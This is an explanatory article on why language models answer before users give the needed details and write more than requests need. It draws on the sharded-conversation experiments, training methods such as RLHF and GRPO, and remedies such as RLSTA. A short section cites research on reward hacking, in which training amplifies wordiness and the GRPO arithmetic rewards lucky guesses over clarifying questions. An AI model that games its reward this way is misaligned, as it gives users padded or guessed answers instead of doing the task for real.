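# Premature and Overlong Answers in Language Models

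## What counts as a premature or overlong answer, and how chat models are trained

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often answer a request before the user has given the details that determine the answer. They also often write more than the request needs. Researchers have measured both behaviors, traced them partly to how companies train chat models, and tested ways to reduce them.

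In an invented conversation, a user asks, "How much paint do I need for my bedroom?" and gives no measurements. The model assumes a room of 4 by 3 metres with walls 2.5 metres high, two coats on the walls and ceiling, and paint that covers about 10 square metres per litre. It arrives at 9.4 litres, then goes on to primer, rollers, drying times and colour, for about 400 words in all. The user replies, "Only the wall behind the bed, 4 metres by 2.5, two coats." The model apologises and removes the other walls from its calculation, but it leaves in the ceiling, which the user never mentioned, and so gives 4.4 litres instead of the correct 2.

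The user's first message is an underspecified instruction, meaning that it lacks a detail needed to settle the right answer. The figure of 9.4 litres is a premature answer, meaning a full answer that comes before the conversation contains the information that determines it. The advice on rollers and drying times also makes the reply an overlong answer, meaning that a shorter reply would serve the request equally well. A one-line question about which walls the user meant and how big they were would have been better. The two failures often occur together, but a bare "9.4 litres" would have been premature and short, while four hundred words in reply to a user who had given every measurement would have been overlong without being premature.

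### Missing details and provisional guesses

People often leave out part of an instruction. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) cites an experiment in which hired annotators had to convey a complete instruction through a chat window. They conveyed all of it only 34% of the time.

To call an answer premature, someone has to decide which details it depends on. In the bedroom example, the colour of the carpet is also missing, but nobody needs it. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) broke each task into single facts, revealed one fact per user message in random order, and fixed beforehand a set of facts sufficient for the answer. A conversation counts as underspecified until the last fact in that set has appeared. Eight people checked the labels and found that some sets included facts that merely confirmed a default, so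 the researchers had to cut those sets down. In 21% of the conversations, the sufficient facts all appear before the last message, so a model that always waited for the last message would wait too long in those cases.

Not every guess is a premature answer. Laban and Hayashi sort model replies into seven kinds, adapting a scheme by Herlihy and colleagues, and illustrate them with a dog that has run some distance from a house. "The dog is 50 meters away from the house" is an answer attempt: complete, and with no condition attached. A reply that gives one distance in case the dog started in the house and another in case it started at the park is hedging. A reply with one question is a clarification, and one with several is an interrogation. (The rest are general discussion, refusal and an empty reply.)

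A provisional guess is a form of hedging. It states its assumption so the user can correct it. For the bedroom, the reply might be "You need 9.4 litres for all four walls and the ceiling of a 4-by-3-metre room, but much less for a single wall. Which are you painting?" *MTRAG-UN* (2026), a benchmark of conversations in which models answer from a collection of documents, bases the form of such a reply on how many things the user might mean. With two or three candidates, the reply should describe each and ask which one the user means. For example, if the user asks about an unnamed astronaut, the reply should give a line each on Ellen Ochoa and Kalpana Chawla and ask the user to choose. With four to eight candidates, it should list them without explanation, and with more than eight, it should only ask what the user means.

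This distinction can be hard to apply in practice. Laban and Hayashi's classifier checks for a complete answer that can be extracted from the reply, and they note that models often surround these answers with explanation or a follow-up question, so some of the early attempts they counted may have included an openly stated assumption.

### Long answers that the task needs

A summary of twenty documents or a worked proof may have to be long, so any measure of excess length needs a baseline. For *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) wrote a minimal sufficient answer to each of 304 simple prompts, meaning the shortest reply that is still correct, clear and enough for a typical user. A model's score on a prompt is the number of characters in its reply beyond that baseline, with a minimum of zero. If the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, "Canberra" scores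 0 and a 208-character paragraph containing the name scores 200. Across 76 models, the median excess varied by about a factor of ten.

Borisov and colleagues revised or removed any prompt on which reviewers kept disagreeing about the minimal answer. Their test is therefore a fair measure for simple requests, but it doesn't show how long an explanation of a medical diagnosis should be. Sixty of the prompts carry almost no information: a row of punctuation, a bare number, or "it doesn't work". For a message like "it doesn't work", the baseline is a short question, such as "What do you need help with?" A troubleshooting guide would be both premature, because it guesses at the problem, and overlong.

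Many current models also write out reasoning before the visible reply, and the user may never read it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training chat models, gives the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish. DeepSeek V3 replied with the poem. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, first wrote several paragraphs of notes on imagery and rhyme, and then the poem. On harder problems the notes can run to thousands of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and with this kind of training more tokens tend to go with better results. Only the visible reply counts when judging whether an answer is overlong. Long reasoning takes time and costs money, but the user doesn't have to read it, and it may make a short, correct reply possible.

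### Turns and context

Within a conversation, a chat model works from text alone. Each message from the user or the model is a turn. Before every reply, software joins all the turns so far into one sequence, called the context, with markers that show who wrote each part. The sequence ends with a marker that opens the model's next turn, and the model continues from there.

In a toy example from Lambert, a user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting, the model replies "Oh just 6", and the user asks whether it is sure. The model processes all three messages as one text to produce its second reply. Its earlier replies are therefore part of the input every time it answers.

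In the bedroom conversation, the context for the second reply holds 21 words from the user and about 400 from the model. It includes measurements the model made up as well as ones the user supplied. The markers show who wrote what, but nothing in the text flags the ceiling as a guess. A provisional answer would have flagged it, which is one practical advantage over a premature answer. A longer first reply also has room for more such guesses. The damage can be large. Laban and Hayashi found that performance dropped by an average of 39% when a task's details arrived over several turns instead of all at once.

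### How companies train chat models

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting model extends patterns in text and does not yet act as an assistant. Lambert notes that it might continue "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and then Italy.

Fine-tuning on example replies changes this. The model still predicts tokens, but now in conversations in the chat format. Developers score its predictions only on the replies, so it learns to write replies rather than user messages. Early recipes used about ten thousand examples, and Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, used about a million. The model learns whatever the examples have in common, so if nearly all of them give a finished answer straight away, it learns to do that too.

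Example replies show a model what a good reply looks like, and preference training adds information about which of two decent replies is better. People, or another AI model, compare two replies to the same prompt and pick one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use these choices to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, describes making a reward model by removing the last layer of the fine-tuned language model and training it to output a score.

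The Bradley-Terry formula connects the scores with the choices. For a prompt *x* and two replies *y*₁ and *y*₂ with scores *r*, the probability that a judge prefers the first is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives the 400-word paint reply a score of 2 and the one-line question a score of 1. The formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Only the difference counts, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result. Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. A gap of 1 therefore means the model predicts that judges would pick the higher-scoring reply about 73 times in 100, but the scores don't include the judges' reasons.

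In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes replies to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. In the InstructGPT set-up, each episode ends after a single reply is scored, so the score doesn't directly reflect how that reply would have affected the rest of a conversation.

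The score is also only a stand-in for what people want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models exploit such stand-ins, lists wordiness among the surface traits that training amplifies because they go along with high scores. Length bias is a scorer's preference for longer text that better content doesn't explain.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a method that learns from the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO adjusts the language model directly to make the chosen reply in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one, measuring both probabilities against those from a fixed reference copy of the model.

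In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program replaces the judge that scores replies. One of Lambert's examples asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The program reads the final number in the reply and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs tests. This removes human taste from the scoring, but the program checks only the final answer, and Wang and colleagues argue that this encourages guessing. They make that argument in a survey, not from an experiment, but the arithmetic of a widely used algorithm shows how it could happen.

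That algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for a mathematics model. The model writes several answers to one question, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the rewards of the whole group. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the formula for right-or-wrong rewards. With *G* answers and a reward *r* of 1 or 0 for each, the advantage of answer *i* is

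$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their mean. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so padding in a correct answer gets credit along with the step that solved the problem.

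Now suppose that an underspecified question has slipped into the training set, and the model writes four replies to it. Three are guesses, one of which happens to match the stored answer, and the fourth asks for the missing detail. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The lucky guess gets an advantage of +1.73. The two wrong guesses get −0.58 each, and so does the question. Asking counts against the model exactly as much as being wrong. If all the problems are complete, nothing is missing and there is no reason to ask, but then the training contains no case in which asking pays off either. (When every reply in a group earns the same reward, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that group.)

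Companies combine these stages in different ways. According to Lambert, DeepSeek R1 was trained on example replies, then with a large run of RLVR, then on a second round of example replies, and finally with a mixture of RLVR and preference training. The developers of the most complex models have not released full details of how they trained them. This makes it hard to tell which stage gave a finished assistant a habit, so experiments in which researchers train a model themselves and change one thing are better evidence about causes than tests of commercial products. The cases address what in training rewards premature or overlong answers and what reduces them.

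## The sharded-conversation experiment

Laban and Hayashi measured how much worse models perform when details arrive late. They took tasks that models can do from one complete instruction and split each instruction into pieces, or shards. In a sharded conversation, a simulated user reveals at most one shard per turn. They tested 15 models in more than 200,000 conversations, including single-turn ones for comparison, at a cost of about $5,000. The paper won a Best Paper Award at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Other researchers can repeat the experiment using Microsoft's public code repository, *Lost in Conversation* (2026).

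### The snowball problem

In one of the math problems, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to reach 60. Laban and Hayashi divide the problem into five messages. The user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds in separate messages that the fight is with his sister, that he makes 20 an hour, that he wants 60 in total, and finally that two melt every 15 minutes.

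After four messages, the answer appears to be 60 / 20 = 3 hours. The fifth message adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, or eight an hour, so the pile grows by only 20 − 8 = 12 an hour and Jay needs 60 / 12 = 5 hours. "3 hours" is a premature answer but an understandable one, since nothing in the first four messages suggests that snowballs melt. It matters more whether the model gets to 5 after the fifth message. A model that guessed a rate and a target after the first message has more to correct.

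A language model cut each original instruction into pieces and reworded them as casual messages. The researchers then ran each problem ten times with the original wording, ten times with all the pieces in one message, and ten times with every piece except the first shuffled. If either rewritten version scored below 80% of the original's score, they dropped the problem, because a detail had probably gone missing. Two of the researchers reviewed every remaining instruction by hand.

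In the conversations, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini plays the user. Its prompt describes a lazy, hurried person who volunteers little. It picks the piece of the instruction that best fits the conversation so far, so if the tested model asks how fast Jay works, the next message gives the rate. GPT-4o-mini also sorts each reply into one of the seven kinds described earlier and extracts the answer from any attempt, so that the surrounding text doesn't affect the score. The tested model isn't told that the instruction is incomplete.

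A conversation ends when the model answers correctly or the user has no pieces of the instruction left, and the model is scored on its best attempt. It can make five attempts when the instruction comes in five pieces but only one when it comes whole, and a lucky guess gets full credit. This scoring favours the sharded conversations, so a drop in their scores is more convincing.

### Average score, aptitude and unreliability

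The six tasks come from existing benchmarks, with 92 to 120 instructions each. In four of them, a right answer scores 100 and a wrong one scores 0: writing a Python function, writing a database query, choosing the right calls to software tools such as a music player, and solving an elementary math problem. The other two, writing a caption for a table and summarizing about twenty documents, also allow scores in between. The caption's score measures its overlap with captions that people wrote. Another language model scores the summary on how much of the relevant material it covers and whether it cites the right documents. In both tasks the user asks for an updated version every turn, so the models could not wait before answering.

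The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the best available in spring 2025. Chat models choose words partly at random, so the same task can go differently each time. Laban and Hayashi therefore ran each instruction ten times per model and condition, and computed three numbers from the ten scores *S*:

$$P = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} S_i \qquad A = \mathrm{percentile}_{90}(S) \qquad U = \mathrm{percentile}_{90}(S) - \mathrm{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

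*P* is the average score. *A*, the aptitude, is roughly the model's score on a good run, and *U*, the unreliability, is the gap between its scores on good and bad runs. If a model solves the snowball problem in six runs out of ten, its average is 60, its aptitude is 100 and its unreliability is also 100. The researchers then average each number over all the instructions.

Two models can have the same average score but very different aptitude and unreliability. Suppose each gets ten instructions and averages 60. The first solves six of the instructions in every run and the other four in none, so its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. The second solves nine of the instructions in six or seven runs out of ten and never solves the last one, so its aptitude and unreliability are both 90. Starting again would often help with the second model but never with the first.

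These percentiles are coarse on right-or-wrong tasks, because any number of successes from two to eight out of ten gives an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. A model that drops from ten successes to two therefore shows no loss of aptitude. If aptitude stays about the same in sharded conversations, models can still solve the tasks sometimes, but they may do so much less often.

### How far scores fall

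Every model did worse on every task when the pieces came one per turn. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest average on complete instructions, scored as follows:

| Task | Complete instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn | Share of complete-instruction score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 | 70% |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 | 45% |
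| Tool calls | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 | 37% |
| Table captions | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 | 84% |
| Math problems | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 | 71% |
| Summaries | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 | 80% |

The shares in the last column average about 65%, a loss of 35%. The same calculation for all 15 models gives the average loss of 39% mentioned earlier.

Laban and Hayashi also write that performance fell from 90% to 65%, a drop of 25 points, or 28% of the starting score. The 39% is larger because it gives each task's relative loss equal weight, however low the starting score. GPT-4o's summary score, for example, fell only 13 points, from 23.9 to 10.6, but lost more than half its value. The 90 can't be an average over all six tasks, since even Gemini 2.5 Pro averages only 78 on complete instructions. It is closer to what the stronger models score on the right-or-wrong tasks. The 39% is safer to quote, as long as readers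 understand that it is a relative loss.

Rewording explains little of the drop in scores. When the models got all the pieces in one message, they kept 95.1% of their original score on average. Smaller models were more sensitive to the new wording and kept between 86% and 92%.

Most of the loss was in reliability. Aptitude fell by about 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%, from an average of about 23.5 points to 50. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the 90th-percentile score fell from 83 to 71 and the 10th-percentile score from 70 to 20. With complete instructions, the more capable models were also more reliable. That advantage disappeared in the sharded conversations, where unreliability ranged from 44 to 63 points across all 15 models.

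Stronger models lost about the same share of their scores as weaker ones. Llama 3.1 8B kept 62.5% of its score and GPT-4.1 kept 61.8%. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek R1, lost about as much as the rest, and their replies were on average 33% longer than those of the other models.

In one of two smaller experiments on what triggers the drop, the researchers split 31 fairly complex instructions into one to eight pieces. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 points with everything in one message, 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight. They conclude that the number of pieces matters little once there are at least two. That seems too strong for GPT-4o, although the first split increased its unreliability the most.

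In the other, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a German document that arrived two sentences at a time, and neither lost anything. A new pair of sentences adds to a translation without making the earlier part wrong, whereas the melting snowballs change the whole answer. So a conversation with several turns isn't harmful in itself. (The overlap score for translations may miss some problems of consistency across a document.)

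### Do early answers cause the drop?

Laban and Hayashi partly blame premature answers for the models' poor performance. To support this, they grouped conversations by when the model first attempted an answer. The average score was 30.9 for first attempts in the first fifth of the conversation and rose steadily to 64.4 for those in the last fifth. All 15 models scored higher in the last group than in the first, though DeepSeek R1 peaked at 66.4 in the fourth group and fell to 50.2 in the last.

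The difference is large, but it was measured only on code and math. On the other four tasks, the models nearly always attempted an answer in the first turn, so the timing varied too little to study. The comparison also pools easy and hard instructions. If models tend to guess early on problems they would have failed anyway, the gap would appear even if guessing early did no harm.

The stopping rule could also widen the gap. A conversation ends as soon as an answer is correct, so a successful first attempt always comes in the last turn. If the researchers measured progress against the number of turns that took place, rather than the number of pieces, every successful first attempt would fall into the latest group.

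Making models wait is a better test. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes four ways to do this without retraining. One was a rule against answering until the user had stated every necessary value, and another made the model begin each reply by saying whether it was ready. In the other two, a separate check by either GPT-4o-mini or the tested model itself decided each turn whether the model could attempt an answer. None of the four consistently beat ordinary sharded conversations, and many combinations of model and method did worse.

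This counts against the idea that holding back answers is enough. Premature answers could still be part of the problem, because the methods work only if the model or the judge can tell when something is missing. In the snowball problem, a sensible judge would accept "3 hours" after the fourth message. Forcing a model to wait can also change more than when it answers. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), models whose early answers the researchers rejected then asked more questions than the rule required, perhaps because the rejection indicated that they had too little information.

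### Answer bloat and long replies

A model that has already answered tends to build on what it wrote. In one sharded conversation, a user asks Llama 3.1 8B for the total calories in Andrew's pastries. The model makes up four pastries, including a chocolate croissant and a hazelnut tiramisu strip, and estimates the calories in each. Over several turns, the user then explains that Andrew made 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins, and that a mini pastry has a third of the calories of a normal one. A normal cinnamon roll has 600 calories and a normal blueberry muffin has 450, so the correct total is 40,000 + 45,000 = 85,000 calories.

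The model keeps its invented pastries as types A to D and adds the real ones as types E and F. When it learns about mini sizes, it recalculates the croissant. It eventually works out 40,000 for the rolls and 45,000 for the muffins, but in separate replies. It never adds them up, and its last answer is 45,000.

Laban and Hayashi found that answers grew longer with each attempt across code, database queries, captions and summaries, an effect they call answer bloat. They measured the length of the answer itself, such as the program, excluding the explanation around it. Final answers in sharded conversations were 20–300% longer than answers to complete instructions. The summary task had a limit of 300 words, which the models largely respected in a single turn but often exceeded over several.

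Some of that growth may come from the mix of problems. Only an instruction with many pieces can lead to a tenth attempt, and such instructions probably need longer answers anyway. The comparison of correct answers is stronger evidence. Correct programs from sharded conversations averaged 850 characters, 27% longer than the 668 for correct programs written from complete instructions. Correct database queries were 14% longer. The models solved fewer problems in sharded conversations, and if those were mainly the easier ones, their solutions should have been shorter.

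The researchers also looked at the length of whole replies. For each model and instruction they ranked the ten sharded runs by average reply length, and put two runs in each of five groups, from shortest to longest. This removes the problem of easy and hard instructions, because every group contains the same ones. On five of the six tasks the shortest replies went with better scores than the longest:

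| Task | Shortest replies | Median | Longest replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 55.3 | 48.9 | 42.5 |
| Math problems | 62.9 | 62.1 | 56.1 |
| Database queries | 43.8 | 37.3 | 31.3 |
| Tool calls | 41.5 | 54.2 | 50.8 |
| Table captions | 25.0 | 24.0 | 21.8 |
| Summaries | 15.4 | 13.5 | 10.3 |

The average over all six tasks falls from 40.7 for the shortest replies to 35.6 for the longest, a much smaller gap than the one for timing. Laban and Hayashi prefer the explanation that longer replies contain more assumptions, which the model later confuses with what the user said. That fits the pastry conversation, but the experiment didn't control the length of replies, so failure could also be causing the length. A run that succeeds early stops before its answers have grown, while a failing run continues and its answers get longer. Scoring is a separate problem for captions and summaries.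 The overlap score for captions directly penalizes superfluous words, and the researchers cut longer summaries to 300 words before scoring them.

### Replacing the model's earlier replies

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an intervention on the same 627 instructions, whereas the timing and length comparisons were observational. They took finished sharded conversations, kept the user's messages word for word, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last reply again. If its earlier replies had been misleading it, the new answer should be better.

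Across 2,973 conversations with five models, the average score rose only slightly, from 55.0 to 57.7. Scores for tool calls rose by 22 points, but scores for code fell by 13, probably because an earlier program contains useful work as well as wrong guesses. On tasks graded as right or wrong, 51% of failures became successes and 15% of successes became failures.

Some of those changes are due to chance, since a model can give a different answer when it tries again. Li and colleagues checked this on 40 conversations with one model, Qwen3-14B, most of them chosen because they had gone wrong. In those conversations, replacing the earlier replies scored 36 points higher than rewriting only the last reply. A drawback of the method is that the user's messages were responses to text that is no longer there.

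The researchers also tested whether length alone does the damage. In 264 conversations, replacing the original replies with a single "Acknowledged" produced a gain of 6.9 points, and repeating the word to match the original length produced a gain of 6.8. The damage came from the content of the earlier replies and apparently not from their length. This suggests that extra text in an overlong answer harms the rest of a conversation when it includes guesses or other misleading content, while harmless padding mostly wastes the reader's time.

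Li and colleagues also tested 237 conversations that had gone wrong, replacing one reply at a time and having the model redo everything after it. In 64% of the conversations, at least one replacement raised the score. Replacing earlier replies tended to help more, but only slightly (a correlation of −0.14), so a bad guess can apparently do harm at any point in a conversation. These results leave open whether models trust their wrong answers too much or simply keep to any earlier reasoning, a tendency called contextual inertia.

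### Neglect of the middle turns

A model can also lose track of what the user said without having guessed anything. The summary task shows this because summaries cite their sources and the researchers assigned documents to turns at random. In summaries written after the eighth turn, 20% of citations went to documents from that turn and only 8% each to documents from the second and third turns. An even spread would give each turn about 12%. Nearly all of the preference was for the latest documents. Those from the first turn got 13%, although Laban and Hayashi describe the pattern as a preference for both the first and last turns. The effect was typically weaker in more capable models.

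### Reminders, hints and lower randomness

If models forget or misread scattered details, repeating those details should help. Laban and Hayashi tried two ways of repeating them on the four right-or-wrong tasks. In a recap, the user reveals all the pieces as usual and then adds a last message that lists them again. In cumulative repetition, which they call "snowball", every message repeats all the earlier pieces before adding a new one.

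GPT-4o scored 93.0 with complete instructions and 59.1 in sharded conversations. A recap raised the sharded score to 76.6, recovering about half of the loss, while cumulative repetition raised it only to 65.3. GPT-4o-mini scored 86.8 with complete instructions and 50.4 in sharded conversations, which rose to 66.5 with a recap and 61.8 with repetition. The recap helped more but is less realistic, since no one can tell in advance which message will be a user's last.

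The recap's last message contains all the pieces, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points below the 90.9 it got when the same pieces came in one message at the start of a conversation. This happened even though the recap followed several other chances to answer. The main difference is the earlier conversation, which suggests that it hurt performance. The result supports the researchers' advice that users whose conversation has gone wrong ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it into one instruction, then take that to a new chat. The researchers did not test that exact procedure, and the model's summary could miss a detail or carry over a guess.

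The researchers added a sentence to GPT-4o's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, saying that the user might leave things out and that the model could ask for clarification. This raised the average score only slightly, from 59.1 to 60.2. The code score rose by about seven points, but the tool-call score fell by six.

Finally, they lowered the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. At zero, the model should nearly always pick the most probable word. With complete instructions, this cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8. In sharded conversations, it fell only from 41.0 to 29.7, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. Small differences remain at zero because of how the hardware rounds numbers, and one different word in an early turn can change the rest of the conversation.

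### Simulated users and real ones

Laban and Hayashi call their experiment a stress test, not a measurement of ordinary conversations. It covers only English text and tasks with checkable answers, so it doesn't show whether models get lost when helping someone write a story. The simulated user states the goal in the first message and has always supplied every detail by the end. Real users misunderstand terms, give up or want something impossible, so the researchers think their figures probably understate the problem.

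That's plausible, but there are also reasons to expect the opposite. The simulated user rarely points out mistakes, while Andrew's friend would presumably object to a hazelnut tiramisu strip. People may also give several details at once, and GPT-4o was more reliable with two pieces than with eight.

Results also depend on which model simulates the user. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) compares different models in this role. With a conventional simulator, GPT-5.4's measured accuracy varied significantly with the model used and appeared to be lower with less capable ones. GPT-4o-mini is small by current standards, although Laban and Hayashi found about 98% of the conversations they checked by hand to be valid.

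### Results for newer models

Laban's team repeated the experiment in February 2026 on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%. Models improved most on Python tasks, where some lost only 10–20%. The article describes the loss as relative to the score when models get all the pieces in one message, while the original 39% is relative to the score with the complete original instruction. Measured against the single-message score, the original loss would have been about 36%, so the real improvement may be about 3 percentage points rather than 6.

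Li and colleagues also tested newer models. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, compared with 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. Grok scored highest on complete instructions but did not have the smallest loss.

These losses are much smaller than the original ones, and much of the difference comes from the method. Both experiments tested GPT-4o on the same instructions, and it lost about 28 points in the original. Li and colleagues set the temperature to zero and scored only the last reply, among other changes. Within their experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna's loss was about 30% smaller than GPT-4o's, a real but modest improvement.

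Splitting a request across messages seems to hurt fact lookup less than writing code or queries. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, split 750 questions into pieces for ten models that answer from retrieved documents. Each question required combining several facts. When the search used all the user's messages so far, answer quality dropped by 11.7% on average. Unreliability rose by 47%, from 13.4 to 19.7 points, while aptitude fell by just 1.9 points, the same pattern as in the original experiment. GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest but lost 5.4 points. Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7, although its unreliability nearly doubled.

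Part of the drop came from rewording the question, which changed the documents the search found. For simple keyword search, this did more harm than spreading the pieces over a conversation. When Handa and Azad retested the recap and cumulative repetition, repeating the details could restore the full single-turn score only with search methods that first use a language model to pick out names or keywords. With the other methods, the score recovered partially.

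Nobody appears to have published sharded results yet for the newest flagship models, such as GPT-6, Claude Fable and Gemini 4.

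## Two explanations for why models do not recover from an early answer

By the last turn of a sharded conversation, the model has every detail that a complete instruction would have given it, but it still does worse than if it had received that instruction at the start. One explanation is contextual inertia, in which the model keeps to its own earlier text even after the user has contradicted it. Another is that the model infers the wrong task from a few scattered fragments of what the user said, and then does that task competently.

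The two explanations suggest different remedies. If old replies keep the model from recovering, a chat system could delete them, or training could teach the model to drop bad reasoning. If misreading is the cause, a remedy has to turn the user's fragments into a clear request.

### Contextual inertia

Chen, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) that contextual inertia is the main reason for these failures. In their example, a user has to get somewhere quickly and the model suggests a ride-hailing service. When the user changes the budget, the model sticks with ride-hailing and suggests looking for a carpool, which takes time the user doesn't have.

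They tested two kinds of conversation. In one, the user adds details piece by piece, as in the sharded experiment. In the other, the user starts with an instruction that looks complete but contains wrong values, then corrects them one at a time. Answering that instruction right away isn't premature, because nothing seems to be missing. Training a model to abstain, by waiting or asking a question, wouldn't help either. If models still fail to recover in the second kind, guessing too soon can't be the whole problem.

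To measure inertia, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each final answer with the reply just before it and rate the similarity of their reasoning as weak, moderate or strong. They then split the conversations by whether the final answer was right. A model that kept good reasoning and dropped bad reasoning should show less similarity in conversations that ended in a wrong answer. The ratings looked about the same in both groups, and most were strong.

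Some of that similarity would appear without any inertia. After the fourth message of the snowball problem, the model has four of the five facts, so even two independent solutions would share many steps. Comparing the final answer with a fresh solution to the complete problem would show how much similarity to expect without inertia.

GPT-4o also sorted failed conversations by three possible causes. The model might have carried forward an error from an earlier reply. An earlier reply might have been reasonable at the time but misleading once the user added more, like "3 hours" in the snowball problem. Or the earlier replies might have been sound, and the model made a mistake in the last turn. GPT-4o attributed 70–90% of failures to earlier replies. The researchers included only problems that the model could usually solve, with a success rate above 70% from a complete instruction.

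A judge reading a failed conversation can usually find an earlier mistake, but that doesn't prove the mistake caused the failure. The replacement experiment by Li and colleagues is a better test of cause. They replaced one reply at a time in degraded conversations on right-or-wrong tasks, and in 48% of these conversations, replacing a single reply turned failure into success. That is well below 70–90%, although the figures aren't directly comparable. If the model had repeated a mistake in three replies, the mistake could still affect the outcome after one of them was replaced.

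Earlier replies are also often harmless or useful. On average, replacing a reply helped in 32% of the positions that Li and colleagues tested, changed nothing in 58% and hurt in 11%. When they replaced all the earlier replies of DeepSeek V3.2, its score fell by 15 points. In Qwen3-14B, they found that attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier parts of the text, did not distinguish replies whose removal helped from those whose removal made no difference. So inertia doesn't seem to come simply from too much attention to one bad reply.

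Models can also keep too little of their earlier work. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models over eight turns of requested changes to a program. Depending on the model, 40–73% of tasks lost some behavior that had been correct, and no model showed a sustained recovery once quality dropped. A model that clung to its earlier text would have kept the working code. The losses came mostly after requests to handle errors or accept more kinds of input, which suggests that the models had trouble fitting new requirements into existing code.

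### Training a model to drop bad reasoning

Chen and colleagues' remedy is a training method called reinforcement learning with single-turn anchors (RLSTA). It uses the model's own answer to the complete instruction as a guide for its late answer.

They first collect conversations and keep those in which the model would have been right more often if it had received everything at once. For each of these, the model writes several versions of its last reply, and GRPO, the algorithm that compares rewards within a group, makes the better ones more likely. The reward has two parts. A program checks whether the final answer is right, which gives *R*ᵥ, either 1 or 0. The other part is the anchor:

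$$R_s = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi_{\text{ref}}\left(m_t \mid i^{\text{full}}, m_{<t}\right)\right)^{1/n}$$

Here *m*₁ to *m*ₙ are the tokens of the reply, *i*^full is the complete instruction, and π_ref is the probability that the original, untrained copy of the model gives to each token. Its input is the complete instruction and the reply so far, without the conversation. The anchor is the geometric mean of these probabilities. It is high if the model could plausibly have written the same reply from the complete instruction alone.

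Suppose a short reply has four tokens, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8. Their product is 0.518, and the fourth root of that, the anchor, is 0.85. If the last token is instead a number left over from an earlier guess, with a probability of 0.05, the product is 0.032 and the anchor falls to 0.42. Without the root, each extra token would lower the score, so short replies would tend to score higher. Taking the root makes the score a geometric mean, which predictable filler can raise slightly.

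The total reward for a group of *G* replies is

$$R = R_v + \frac{1}{G} R_s$$

The anchor's weight is small, so it cannot override the program. A right answer gets a positive advantage as long as at least one reply in the group is wrong. When every reply is wrong, ordinary GRPO learns nothing from the group, but RLSTA can still use the anchor to favor the replies closest to what the model would have written from the complete instruction.

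The researchers trained four small open models on elementary math conversations. The table shows percent accuracy for the original model, ordinary GRPO and RLSTA, in that order.

| Model | Math, details added | Code, details added | Math, values corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.3 / 63.6 / 71.5 | 22.0 / 19.0 / 25.6 | 60.3 / 73.4 / 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.8 / 80.3 / 85.7 | 31.2 / 33.6 / 35.0 | 66.9 / 83.6 / 82.2 |
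| Qwen3-4B | 77.2 / 83.9 / 90.3 | 37.0 / 47.2 / 55.2 | 81.4 / 88.2 / 89.8 |
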